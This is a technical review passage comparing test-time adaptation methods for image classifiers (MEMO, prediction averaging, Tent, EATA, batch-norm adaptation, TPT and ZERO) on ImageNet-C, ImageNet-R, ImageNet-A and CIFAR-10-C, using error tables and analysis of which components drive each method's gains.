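Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on a standard ResNet-50 and on RVT*-small, a small vision transformer designed for robustness. The batch-norm methods also apply to RVT*-small because it has some batch normalization layers. The table gives mCE for ImageNet-C and percent error for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so lower is better for all three.

| Method | Images at a time | ResNet-50: C | R | A | RVT*-small: C | R | A |
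|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 1 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Prediction averaging | 1 | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| Single-point batch-norm adaptation | 1 | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| Tent on single images | 1 | 70.4 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 47.9 | 50.9 | 74.4 |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 256 | 61.6 | 59.7 | 99.8 | 44.3 | 51.0 | 78.3 |
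| Tent, episodic | 64 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 99.7 | – | – | – |
| Tent, online | 64 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 82.1 |
| Tent, all weights | 64 | – | – | – | 44.7 | 74.1 | 81.1 |

On ImageNet-C, averaging is the only method that does worse than no adaptation, and this is true for both networks. With the ResNet-50, it raises mCE by 1.2 points, which is a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy. Batch methods do far better with this network. Online Tent lowers mCE by 22.3 points, compared with 6.8 for MEMO. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) independently reran both methods with a ResNet-50 and also found that Tent did better. With no limit on computing time, the average error on ImageNet-C was 57.3% for Tent and 76.3% for MEMO.

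With RVT*-small, MEMO beats all the batch methods on ImageNet-C while seeing only one image at a time, partly because the batch methods gain less with this network. Online Tent, for example, lowers its mCE by only 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried two changes to Tent on this network. Using other optimizers generally made it worse, and updating all the weights improved its results on ImageNet-C but raised the error on ImageNet-R by 21.8 points. MEMO also updates all the weights and lowered the same error by 8.5 points, so updating them all is not harmful in itself. Tent's errors may have built up from batch to batch, which MEMO's reset prevents.

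On ImageNet-R, averaging lowers the error by 2.6 points for the ResNet-50 and 3.3 points for RVT*-small. For the ResNet-50, single-point batch-norm adaptation gives almost the same gain, and MEMO gives roughly twice as much. Access to batches matters less here than on ImageNet-C, and MEMO with one image does slightly better than batch-norm adaptation with 256 images.

The order reverses on ImageNet-A. Averaging is the best method for both networks, and the batch methods are the worst for RVT*-small, where online Tent raises the error from 73.9% to 82.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the photographs not sharing a common kind of damage, and Tent may do additional harm by making wrong predictions more confident. The RVT*-small results are more informative than the ResNet-50 results because the ResNet-50 starts with an error of 100%. However, averaging leads MEMO on RVT*-small by only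 0.9 points, or about 70 of the 7,500 images, and Zhang and colleagues give no error bars.

Two more ResNet-50s, trained with heavier augmentation for robustness or accuracy, show the same pattern. One used AugMix and DeepAugment, which alters training pictures with image-to-image networks. The other used CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, and MoEx, which mixes the feature statistics of different pictures. Across all four networks, averaging raised mCE on ImageNet-C by 0.9 to 3.6 points, but lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 1.8 to 3.3 points and on ImageNet-A by 1.6 to 5.0 points.

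MEMO improved all twelve of these results. With the MoEx and CutMix network, it lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 5.1 points, from 64.5% to 59.4%, although the published table lists the gain as 3.3. With the same network, MEMO also did slightly better than averaging on ImageNet-A, with an error of 89.0% against 89.5%.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the single-image methods on ImageNet-A, using two versions of the ResNeXt-101 32x8d from the previous section, one trained only on ImageNet and one pretrained on Instagram images.

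| Method | Error on ImageNet-A, ImageNet training only | Error on ImageNet-A, Instagram pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 90.0 | 54.9 |
| Prediction averaging | 83.2 | 49.1 |
| Single-point batch-norm adaptation | 88.8 | 58.9 |
| MEMO | 84.3 | 43.2 |

Averaging gains about six or seven points with both versions. MEMO gains 5.7 points with the ImageNet version and 11.7 with the Instagram version, where it clearly beats averaging. So averaging's lead on ImageNet-A does not hold for every network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MEMO may work especially well with large-scale pretraining, but the evidence comes from a single pretrained model.

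### Separating the gradient step from the rest of MEMO

For the networks in the first table, MEMO includes single-point batch-norm adaptation with $N=16$. The network uses the corrected statistics both to process the augmented copies and to make the final prediction. Prediction averaging, as Zhang and colleagues ran it, uses the uncorrected statistics. It also takes its answer from the augmented copies, while MEMO takes its answer from the original image.

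Three changes turn averaging into MEMO, and the effect of each can be calculated from the published errors. The first is to predict from the original image alone, which gives the unadapted model. The second is to add the corrected statistics, which gives single-point batch-norm adaptation. The third is to add the gradient step, which gives MEMO. The table shows how much the error changes at each step, with negative values for reductions.

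| Change | ResNet-50: C | R | A | RVT*-small: C | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict on the original image instead of the views | −1.2 | +2.6 | +1.6 | −3.6 | +3.3 | +5.0 |
| Correct the normalization statistics | −5.3 | −2.8 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| Take the gradient step | −1.5 | −2.3 | −0.3 | −7.4 | −7.3 | −4.6 |
| Total, from averaging to MEMO | −8.0 | −2.5 | +0.7 | −12.4 | −5.2 | +0.9 |

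For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, MEMO's mCE is 8.0 points lower than averaging's, but the gradient step accounts for only 1.5 of those points. Most of the difference comes from the corrected statistics, which averaging could also have used. Zhang and colleagues report no result for averaging with corrected statistics, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain. With RVT*-small, the gradient step accounts for 7.4 of the 12.4 points, and the corrected statistics for only 1.4. The step also lowers this network's error on ImageNet-R by 7.3 points, compared with 2.3 points for the ResNet-50.

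Predicting on the original image works better than averaging predictions over the augmented views on ImageNet-C, but worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. For RVT*-small on ImageNet-A, predicting on the original image instead of the views raises the error by 5.0 points, and MEMO's gradient step lowers it by 4.6, so MEMO and averaging end up with similar errors. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tried taking MEMO's step before predicting from the views in 54 configurations, and it never improved the averaged prediction.

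On ImageNet-C, MEMO's adaptation step must change the network in some way that helps with the original image even when the averaged prediction is often wrong. RVT*-small has an mCE of 53.0 when it predicts from the views and 49.4 when it predicts from the original, but MEMO lowers this to 40.6. If the step simply transferred the averaged prediction to the original image, it would have raised the mCE. Such a transfer could explain the results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, where the averaged prediction is better than the one for the original.

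The effect of the step is easier to isolate on the Instagram version of the ResNeXt-101, because Zhang and colleagues left the corrected statistics out of MEMO for this network. The step alone lowers its error from 54.9% to 43.2%, which is 5.9 points below averaging. However, they made this choice after finding that the correction harmed the model, which a user without labels could not have checked on the images at hand. Earlier results from Schneider and colleagues did give some reason to expect the harm.

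How much the gradient step helps may also depend on the optimizer, the rule that converts a gradient into a change in the weights. Zhang and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the ResNet-50s, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. They used AdamW for RVT*-small and reused its settings for both versions of the ResNeXt-101. Sukumar and Thayasiyam explain that when AdamW starts afresh for each image, its first step moves nearly every weight by about the same amount, however small the gradient. On ImageNet-A, the gradient step lowered the error by 0.3 to 2.1 points in the three ResNet-50s and by 4.5 to 11.7 points in the three networks that used AdamW. The networks differ in other ways too, so the optimizer is only a possible cause. Zhang and colleagues do not list AdamW among the settings they searched for the ResNet-50s, so their results cannot rule it out.

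### Confidence, agreement and the views

Zhang and colleagues argue that MEMO works because it encourages the model to be both consistent across views and confident. To test this, they replaced its objective with the average entropy of the individual views' predictions, which rewards confidence but does not directly reward agreement. With RVT*-small, this version did worse than MEMO on ImageNet-C (an mCE of 41.2 against 40.6) and ImageNet-R (44.2% error against 43.8%). It did slightly better on ImageNet-A (69.7% error against 69.8%), a difference of seven or eight images.

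The gradient step gains 7.4 points on ImageNet-C, and 6.8 of those remain without the disagreement term. Rewarding agreement therefore adds little in this experiment. One possible reason is that the model uses the same weights for every view and the views mostly show the same content, so a change that makes the model more confident of a class on one view tends to do the same on the others.

A second alternative minimizes the cross-entropy between the predictions for every pair of views. For two predictions $p$ and $q$, this is $-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$. Zhang and colleagues intended this objective to reward only agreement, but it also rewards confidence, as MEMO's objective does. When all views give the same prediction $p$, the cross-entropy equals the entropy of $p$, so it keeps falling as the model becomes more certain. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of agreement.

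They tested all three objectives with a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of ordinary photographs collected for the CIFAR-10 classes. The differences were again small:

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 9.2 | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| Entropy of the average (MEMO) | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Mean entropy of the views | 7.6 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
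| Cross-entropy between pairs of views | 7.6 | 15.3 | 20.0 |

To test whether the augmented copies are needed, Zhang and colleagues ran Tent on single images, resetting it each time. Without copies, there is only one prediction, so the entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy. Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse that Khurana and colleagues saw in this setting by mixing the image's statistics with the training statistics, using $N=16$ as in MEMO.

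On ImageNet-C, this version of Tent gives the ResNet-50 most of the improvement that MEMO's gradient step does. The model scores 71.4 with corrected statistics, which Tent lowers to 70.4 and MEMO to 69.9. For RVT*-small, Tent lowers the score by only 0.1 points, to 47.9, while MEMO reaches 40.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation is important for MEMO's results.

That conclusion is plausible, but Tent also updates only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers, and it used plain gradient descent, whereas MEMO used AdamW for RVT*-small. A version of MEMO that updates all the weights with AdamW but uses only the original image would have isolated the effect of the views, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

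### Why averaging may fail on corrupted images

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why averaging raises mCE on ImageNet-C, so what follows is inferred from how AugMix works and from related results. AugMix leaves the corruption in place, so the model probably makes the same mistake on many of the views, and averaging cannot correct an error they all share. This would explain why averaging fails to lower mCE, but not why mCE rises.

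The harm may come from further degrading images that are already corrupted. AugMix, designed by Hendrycks and colleagues, blends the original image with three altered versions. When these are rotated or shifted, the result resembles a multiple exposure. The main outlines of a sharp photograph survive the blending, but on a blurred one it can remove detail that the classifier still needed.

The same blending may help with noise. Suppose the original gets half the weight and the three altered versions, each shifted by a different few pixels, get a sixth each. Every pixel in the view then combines four independent samples of the noise, and the noise's standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{1/4+3/36}$, or about 58% of its original value. Averaging over AugMix views should therefore do better on noise than on blur, and on CIFAR-10-C it lowered the error for noise and raised it for defocus blur. Because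 mCE gives noise relatively little weight, lower error on noise may not offset higher error on other corruptions.

Unfamiliarity with AugMix images is a less likely explanation. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was exposed to such images throughout training, yet averaging raised its mCE by 1.6 points, slightly more than for the ordinary ResNet-50. Its training may not have included corruptions combined with AugMix, however. Averaging raised mCE most for the two networks that had the lowest mCE without it, possibly because they had more correct predictions that averaging could make wrong.

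*To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026) describes individual images of this kind, mainly in experiments with CLIP. The model classifies the original correctly, but augmentation disrupts the features it relied on, and the final prediction is wrong. Augmented copies help most with images near the boundary between two classes and hardly change predictions that are already stable. The paper's remedy selects the most confident tenth of the copies and keeps those that predict the same class as the original. It then measures how similar their probabilities are to the original's, and adapts the model only if the similarity is low.

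Combined with MEMO on CIFAR-10, this score separated images worth adapting to from images better skipped with an AUC of 97.98% (50% is chance, 100% is perfect). The next-best score, which measures the model's confidence, reached 87.22%. This fits the poor result Zhang and colleagues got from an entropy threshold, since both weaker rules use confidence rather than how the views compare with the original.

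### Different views change the result

Averaging over ordinary crops and mirror images in Hendrycks and Dietterich's test did not cause the kind of loss on corrupted images seen here on ImageNet-C. The networks and procedures differ, but the contrast suggests that the loss comes from AugMix rather than from averaging itself.

Framing has an especially large effect on ImageNet-A. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on it from 0.09% to 14.58% just by enlarging each image and cropping to the center. None of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tried on the standard ResNet-50 got above 1.6%. Many of the objects in ImageNet-A are evidently small and near the middle of the frame. The filter that selected the images used ten crops of each, but apparently none this close.

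Taesiri and colleagues also counted how often a ResNet-50 classified an image correctly in at least one of 36 zoom settings. It did so for 55.7% of ImageNet-A, whereas 36 random guesses among 200 classes would succeed on 18%. At least one view therefore often yields the correct prediction, but a plain average can still be wrong when many other views are misclassified. Zooming to the center raised accuracy for all the ImageNet-trained networks they tested but not for CLIP, which they found needs some background around the object.

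On ImageNet-R, Taesiri and colleagues found that averaging over zoomed-in crops lowered accuracy, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that averaging over AugMix views improved it in all four networks. A close crop of a cartoon or sculpture may show only lines or material, while AugMix usually keeps the whole shape in view. Always zooming out also lowered accuracy, so no fixed change of scale suited these images.

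MEMO also depends on the choice of views. When Taesiri and colleagues replaced AugMix with random crops, MEMO became more accurate with a ResNet-50 on several test sets, but they did not test it on ImageNet-C. Zhang and colleagues had replaced AugMix with random crops and flips on the small images. The error fell from 7.3% to 7.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 14.6% on CIFAR-10.1, but rose from 19.6% to 20.2% on CIFAR-10-C.

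AugMix thus seems to have an advantage for computing gradients on corrupted images, even though averaging predictions over AugMix views does badly on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-A, crops look like the better choice for CLIP too, since Huang and colleagues found that adding AugMix to prompt-tuning methods made them less accurate than using plain crops and flips. Averaging over better views may therefore improve accuracy on ImageNet-A by more than Zhang and colleagues measured.

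## CIFAR-10-C, corruption by corruption

Two studies tested methods separately on each of the 75 conditions in CIFAR-10-C (15 corruptions at five severities). Zhang and colleagues compared prediction averaging with MEMO, and Guha Majumdar and Saha compared three methods that adapt on batches. All five methods lower the mean error, but each raises the error on between five and nine conditions. Averaging raises it on severe blur and severe loss of contrast, while the batch methods raise it on mild changes in appearance.

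### Averaging and MEMO on a network without batch normalization

Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-26 with group normalization, so MEMO could not include single-point batch-norm adaptation and differed from the unadapted model only by the gradient step. With 32 AugMix views per image, averaging predictions lowered the mean error over all conditions from 22.5% to 19.9%, and MEMO lowered it to 19.6%.

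This architecture was chosen to match the one used in an earlier method, test-time training (TTT). TTT trains a network to recognize how an image has been rotated, then trains it further on that task with each test image. This further training lowered the network's error from 22.8% to 21.5%. Plain averaging reached a lower error than TTT without changing any weights.

The table gives percent error at the lowest and highest severity.

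| Corruption | Severity 1: unadapted | Averaging | MEMO | Severity 5: unadapted | Averaging | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 20.8 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 43.5 |
| Shot noise | 16.5 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 44.8 | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| Impulse noise | 15.8 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 50.3 | 42.9 | 43.3 |
| Defocus blur | 9.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 24.1 | 28.3 | 26.4 |
| Glass blur | 38.9 | 35.1 | 34.7 | 47.7 | 44.7 | 44.4 |
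| Motion blur | 11.8 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Zoom blur | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 24.1 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| Snow | 13.9 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 24.1 | 21.4 | 20.9 |
| Frost | 13.4 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| Fog | 9.7 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 28.0 | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| Brightness | 9.4 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 14.1 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| Contrast | 9.6 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 28.3 |
| Elastic | 13.1 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 21.1 |
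| Pixelation | 12.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 43.7 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| JPEG | 16.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 28.3 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Mean | 14.9 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 32.7 | 30.4 | 29.7 |

At severity 1, averaging lowers the error on all 15 corruptions. Much of this gain probably has little to do with the corruption, since averaging also lowers the error on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 9.2% to 7.3%. The gain stays between 2.3 and 3.0 points at every severity, but the unadapted network makes more than twice as many errors at severity 5 as at severity 1. As a result, the share of errors that averaging removes falls from 21% on clean images to 18% at severity 1 and 7% at severity 5.

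Averaging raises the error in nine of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity: motion blur and zoom blur at severities 3 to 5, defocus blur at severities 4 and 5, and contrast at severity 5. The increase is slight at first and grows with severity. MEMO raises the error in five: motion blur and zoom blur at severities 4 and 5, and defocus blur at severity 5.

These results fit the explanation suggested in the previous section, that blending shifted copies of an image averages out noise but removes detail from a blurred picture. At severity 5, averaging lowers the error on the three kinds of noise by 5.0 to 7.4 points. Glass blur is the only blur on which averaging helps, possibly because it scrambles neighboring pixels and so acts partly like noise.

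MEMO's errors mostly follow those of averaging. On noise, averaging does at least as well as MEMO at every severity. About three-quarters of MEMO's small overall lead comes from the three blurs and contrast, and on the other eleven corruptions the two methods differ by 0.1 points on average. With defocus blur at severity 5, MEMO's gradient step raises the error on the original image from 24.1% to 26.4%, about half the increase that averaging causes. After the step, the model seems to repeat on the original image some of the mistakes it makes on the augmented copies.

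The contrast corruption doesn't fit that account. Averaging predictions over the views gives an error of 32.9%, worse than the original image's 29.7%, but a gradient step computed from the same views lowers the original's error to 28.3%. RVT*-small showed the same pattern on ImageNet-C, where averaging made predictions worse and the gradient step improved them.

### Batch methods over the same 75 conditions

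Guha Majumdar and Saha tested batch-norm adaptation, Tent, and EATA, which is a filtered version of Tent. They used a WideResNet-28-10 with batch normalization, trained in the standard way on clean CIFAR-10. Each batch contained 200 images with the same corruption and severity, and each method started from a fresh copy of the network for every combination of corruption and severity. All three methods replaced the stored normalization statistics entirely with those of the current batch.

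EATA raised mean accuracy by 12.25 points, compared with 12.17 for batch-norm adaptation and 13.29 for Tent. The table gives percent error at each severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Severity | Unadapted | Batch-norm adaptation | EATA | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.10 | 9.63 | 9.59 | 9.13 |
| 2 | 18.66 | 11.67 | 11.61 | 10.88 |
| 3 | 25.08 | 13.50 | 13.45 | 12.45 |
| 4 | 32.36 | 16.62 | 16.52 | 15.21 |
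| 5 | 43.51 | 20.44 | 20.31 | 18.58 |

Tent's gradient step improves accuracy over new statistics alone by 0.5 points at severity 1 and 1.9 points at severity 5. On the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy rises from 27.1% to 63.7% with new statistics and to 67.0% with Tent.

Guha Majumdar and Saha don't treat Tent's lead as established, because the 95% confidence intervals for the mean gains overlap (10.3 to 16.3 points for Tent, 9.4 to 15.1 for batch-norm adaptation). But those intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions leave far more room for improvement than others, which affects all the methods alike, so comparing methods within each condition is more informative. The mean absolute difference between Tent and EATA is 1.08 points, and Tent's mean lead is 1.04 points, so EATA can't have been ahead often or by much.

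The next table shows the average reduction in error, in percentage points, for each family of corruptions. The figures for averaging and MEMO come from Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-26, so only the columns for the same network are directly comparable.

| Family | Averaging | MEMO | Batch-norm adaptation | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5.3 | 5.2 | 25.9 | 28.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | 0.6 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
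| Weather | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Digital | 2.6 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 |

Noise gives the largest gains in both studies. Blur is the worst corruption family for averaging but the second best for the batch methods. New batch statistics can rescale features that blur has weakened, but augmented copies of a blurred image are still blurred.

Tent lowered accuracy on six conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Batch-norm adaptation and EATA lowered it on the same six and on fog at severity 2. The unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate on these conditions. On brightness at severity 1, Tent lost 1.14 points, EATA 0.89 and batch-norm adaptation 0.79.

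Nado and colleagues explained such a loss on ImageNetV2 by saying that if the images have barely changed, the stored statistics are still accurate, and a single batch gives a noisier estimate of nearly the same values. Tent then adds a gradient step that makes the predictions more confident, which can help little when most of them are already correct.

### Why EATA stayed close to batch-norm adaptation

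Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, introduced EATA to make Tent cheaper and more stable. It adapts the same normalization parameters by lowering entropy, with three changes:

1. It skips images whose predictions have an entropy above 0.4 times the maximum, because their gradients are unreliable. Among the rest, more confident images get more weight.
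2. It skips images that resemble those it has already used. For this it keeps a running average $m$ of earlier predictions and rejects an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction $p$ and $m$ reaches a threshold $\epsilon$.
3. It adds a penalty $\beta\sum_i \omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{o})^2$ for moving the parameters $\theta_i$ away from their original values $\theta_i^{o}$. The weight $\omega_i$ is larger for parameters that matter more on clean images.

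Skipping uncertain images can greatly reduce error. On ImageNet-C with the strongest Gaussian noise, Tent had an error of 71.6% when it updated on all 50,000 images. With the entropy filter, it updated on only 26,694 images and the error fell to 65.7%. The similarity filter reduced the number of images to 19,121 and the error to 65.0%.

In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment, however, EATA's accuracy differed from batch-norm adaptation's by only 0.09 points on average. They suggest that the reliability filter left too few images to adapt on. Judging by their settings, the similarity filter is the more likely cause. They used $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\beta=2{,}000$, Niu and colleagues' values for ImageNet, rather than the 0.4 and 1 that Niu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

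The threshold has to suit the number of classes. Suppose the running average is spread evenly over $C$ classes. The similarity is then

$$\cos(p,m)=\frac{\sum_c p_c m_c}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}=\frac{1}{\lVert p\rVert\sqrt{C}}.$$

It is lowest when $p$ puts all its probability on one class, which gives $1/\sqrt{C}$ for $C$ classes. With 1,000 classes this minimum is 0.03, so confident predictions can fall below a threshold of 0.05. With ten classes it is 0.32, so no prediction can.

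The filter does not apply to the first batch, because no running average exists yet. But 200 images from ten equally common classes should make the average nearly even. After that, an image could pass only if its class made up less than about 2% of the average. EATA would then make one update and stop, so it would amount to batch-norm adaptation with slightly altered parameters. This is an inference, because Guha Majumdar and Saha do not report how many images passed the filters. The much stronger penalty may also have kept the parameters from changing much.

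When Niu and colleagues ran EATA with their own settings, it used an average of 8,153 of the 10,000 images in each CIFAR-10-C condition. Its error on a ResNet-26 with batch normalization was 19.7%, compared with 20.2% for Tent. The near-tie with batch-norm adaptation is therefore weak evidence of how EATA performs on CIFAR-10-C when its settings suit ten classes.

### Batch size and a stream of 256 batches

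Guha Majumdar and Saha also varied the batch size on six corruptions at severities 3 and 5. The unadapted network's accuracy on these conditions was 68.51%.

| Batch size | Batch-norm adaptation | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.27 | 83.82 | 82.28 |
| 128 | 83.35 | 85.06 | 83.39 |
| 512 | 83.62 | 84.77 | 83.80 |

Batch-norm adaptation improved with batch size in all 12 conditions, as expected, since larger batches give less noisy statistics. Tent got worse in seven of them when the batch size rose from 128 to 512 images. Ten thousand images make 79 batches of 128 but 20 of 512, so Tent takes far fewer gradient steps with the larger batches. *Adapt in the Wild* reports a similar dip for Tent on mixed ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, with batches of about a thousand, and also attributes it to too few updates at a fixed learning rate. Neither experiment varied the number of steps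 separately from the batch size.

Test-time adaptation can become much less accurate when batches are very small. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) includes results for CMF, an adaptation method, applied to the batch-norm layers of a WideResNet-28. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 19.1% with batches of 16 images, 28.5% with batches of four and 41.4% with batches of two.

To look for gradual damage, Guha Majumdar and Saha ran each method through 256 consecutive batches at severity 5 without resetting it. The corruption changed every 32 batches. Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, with 160 batches of other corruptions in between. Tent's accuracy rose from 74.37% to 76.37% on the second round of Gaussian noise and from 86.52% to 86.67% on the second round of motion blur. Batch-norm adaptation scored 72.46% on Gaussian noise and 85.94% on motion blur in both rounds.

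Batch-norm adaptation carries nothing over between batches, so its identical scores suggest that the second round reused the same images in the same batches. If so, some of Tent's improvement was on images it had already adapted to. The test still shows no sign of collapse, but it is short and covers only one severity.

### Harm at opposite ends of the severity scale

Averaging harmed only conditions at severity 3 or above, while batch-norm adaptation harmed only conditions at severity 3 or below. From severity 1 to severity 5, the share of errors removed falls from 18% to 7% for averaging and rises from 26% to 53% for batch-norm adaptation. Averaging harmed the severe forms of contrast and defocus blur, and the batch methods harmed the mildest forms.

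The CIFAR-10-C pattern, which suggests averaging for mild corruption and batch adaptation for severe corruption, does not appear on ImageNet-C, where Niu and colleagues report results for both methods on one ResNet-50. Averaging over 64 views raised the error on 12 of 15 corruptions at severity 1 and on eight at severity 5. On severe contrast loss, averaging lowered the error from 94.6% to 87.6%, whereas on CIFAR-10-C it raised the error. On both datasets, averaging lowered the error on severe noise and raised it on severe defocus and motion blur.

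Batch-norm adaptation lowered the ResNet-50's error in all 75 conditions, including the mildest brightness change. Niu and colleagues gave the training statistics half the weight, whereas Guha Majumdar and Saha discarded them. Including the training statistics may prevent the small accuracy losses on mild corruptions, but the two studies also used different datasets and networks.

The two CIFAR-10-C studies also started from networks with different weaknesses. *Neuro-Modulated Hebbian Learning for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) lists severity-5 errors for an unadapted network that matches the WideResNet's mean error (43.5%) and its error on impulse noise (72.9%). This network misclassifies 46.9% of images with defocus blur, compared with 24.1% for the ResNet-26, but only 9.3% of brightened images, compared with 14.1%. A network that makes more errors on severe blur has more to gain from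 any correction. On severe contrast loss, Tent reached about 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for the matching unadapted network.

A network's unadapted error affects the comparison between methods even when depth is the same. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-26 had an unadapted error of 22.5% with group normalization and 28.4% with batch normalization. Tent cut the batch-norm version's error by 8.2 points to 20.2%, while averaging cut the group-norm version's error by only 2.6 points to 19.9%. Tent's final error was slightly higher even though it adapted on batches of 64 images and averaging used one image at a time.

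How a network is trained can affect its error more than anything done at test time. In *Greedy Policy Search*, Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) trained a WideResNet-28-10, the architecture Guha Majumdar and Saha used, for 2,000 passes over the data with strong random alterations to the images. Without adaptation, its error on CIFAR-10-C was 8.0%, compared with 26.5% for the ordinarily trained network and 13.3% for that network with Tent. The alterations included changes of contrast and brightness, so they partly overlapped with the test corruptions. Averaging the strongly augmented network's predictions over 100 random crops and flips lowered its error to 7.1%.

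Molchanov and colleagues also searched for better views. Their method picks from about a thousand candidate alterations, each time adding the one that most improves the averaged prediction on clean, labeled images. These views lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C to 6.7%. On ImageNet-C, 20 random crops and flips raised a ResNet-50's mCE from 68.7 to 70.1, while 20 views chosen by the search lowered it to 67.3. Random crops and flips can therefore do harm on ImageNet-C, as AugMix can, though the ImageNet-C images are already cropped, and Molchanov and colleagues had set the crop sizes for full pictures.

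Averaging can lower accuracy even on uncorrupted images if the network has not learned to handle the augmented views. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) trained four kinds of model without augmentation on three sets of small medical images. Averaging over 50 flipped, rotated, cropped and recolored views lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, by as much as 31.6 points for a ResNet-18 on tissue slides. With a single view, accuracy on that task fell by up to 43 points, so using more views recovered only part of the drop. Medeiros concludes that the views are themselves a distribution shift.

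Medeiros also averaged predictions using normalization statistics re-estimated from augmented images, a combination Zhang and colleagues did not test. On blood-cell images with ten views, this reduced a ResNet-18's loss from 7.2 to 1.3 points when the average also included the original image. On the tissue slides, the re-estimated statistics made the result worse.

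## CLIP with the gradient step removed: the ZERO method

MEMO uses the averaged prediction only to compute a change to the model's weights. If that change rarely alters which class has the highest average probability, one could skip it and answer from the views directly. *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for CLIP. Its method, ZERO, leaves CLIP unchanged and takes a vote among the model's most confident predictions across the views. ZERO was more accurate than TPT, the CLIP version of MEMO, on all five ImageNet test sets in the paper, and almost ten times as fast.

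### How CLIP classifies and what TPT changes

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. To set up a classifier, one inserts each class name into a template, as in "a photo of a lighthouse", and encodes the resulting phrases. If $v$ is the embedding of the image $x$ and $t_c$ the text embedding for class $c$, the probability of that class is

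$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v,t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(v,t_k)/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the class probabilities. Suppose there are only two classes, and an image has a similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a lighthouse" and 0.25 with "a photo of a windmill". A temperature of 0.01 gives the lighthouse a probability of 88%.

Because the class embeddings depend on the template, changing the template changes the classifier without altering either encoder. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, used MEMO's objective to do this. Their method, TPT, treats each image as follows:

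1. It makes 63 random crops, which gives 64 views with the original.
2. It classifies all 64 and keeps the tenth with the lowest entropy, or six views.
3. It averages the probabilities of these six views and computes the entropy of the average.
4. It takes one AdamW step to lower that entropy, changing only the embeddings of the four template tokens "a photo of a".
5. It classifies the original image with the new template, then restores the old one.

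Shu and colleagues tuned the template because changing the encoders can distort what CLIP learned in training. In their tests, tuning the template improved accuracy most, and tuning the image encoder gave the worst results. The confidence filter in step 2 removes crops that miss the object if the model is unsure about them. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the filter raised TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 3.0 points, and its average accuracy over ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch from 45.9% to 47.3%.

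Shu and colleagues also tried leaving out the gradient step. On the same five sets, plain averaging over the views scored 42.7%, below the unadapted model's 44.2%, and a majority vote scored 45.2%. They concluded that a simple rule is not enough to make good use of augmented images. But they don't mention a confidence filter for these two baselines, so the filter may account for part of TPT's lead.

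### The gradient favors the class that already leads

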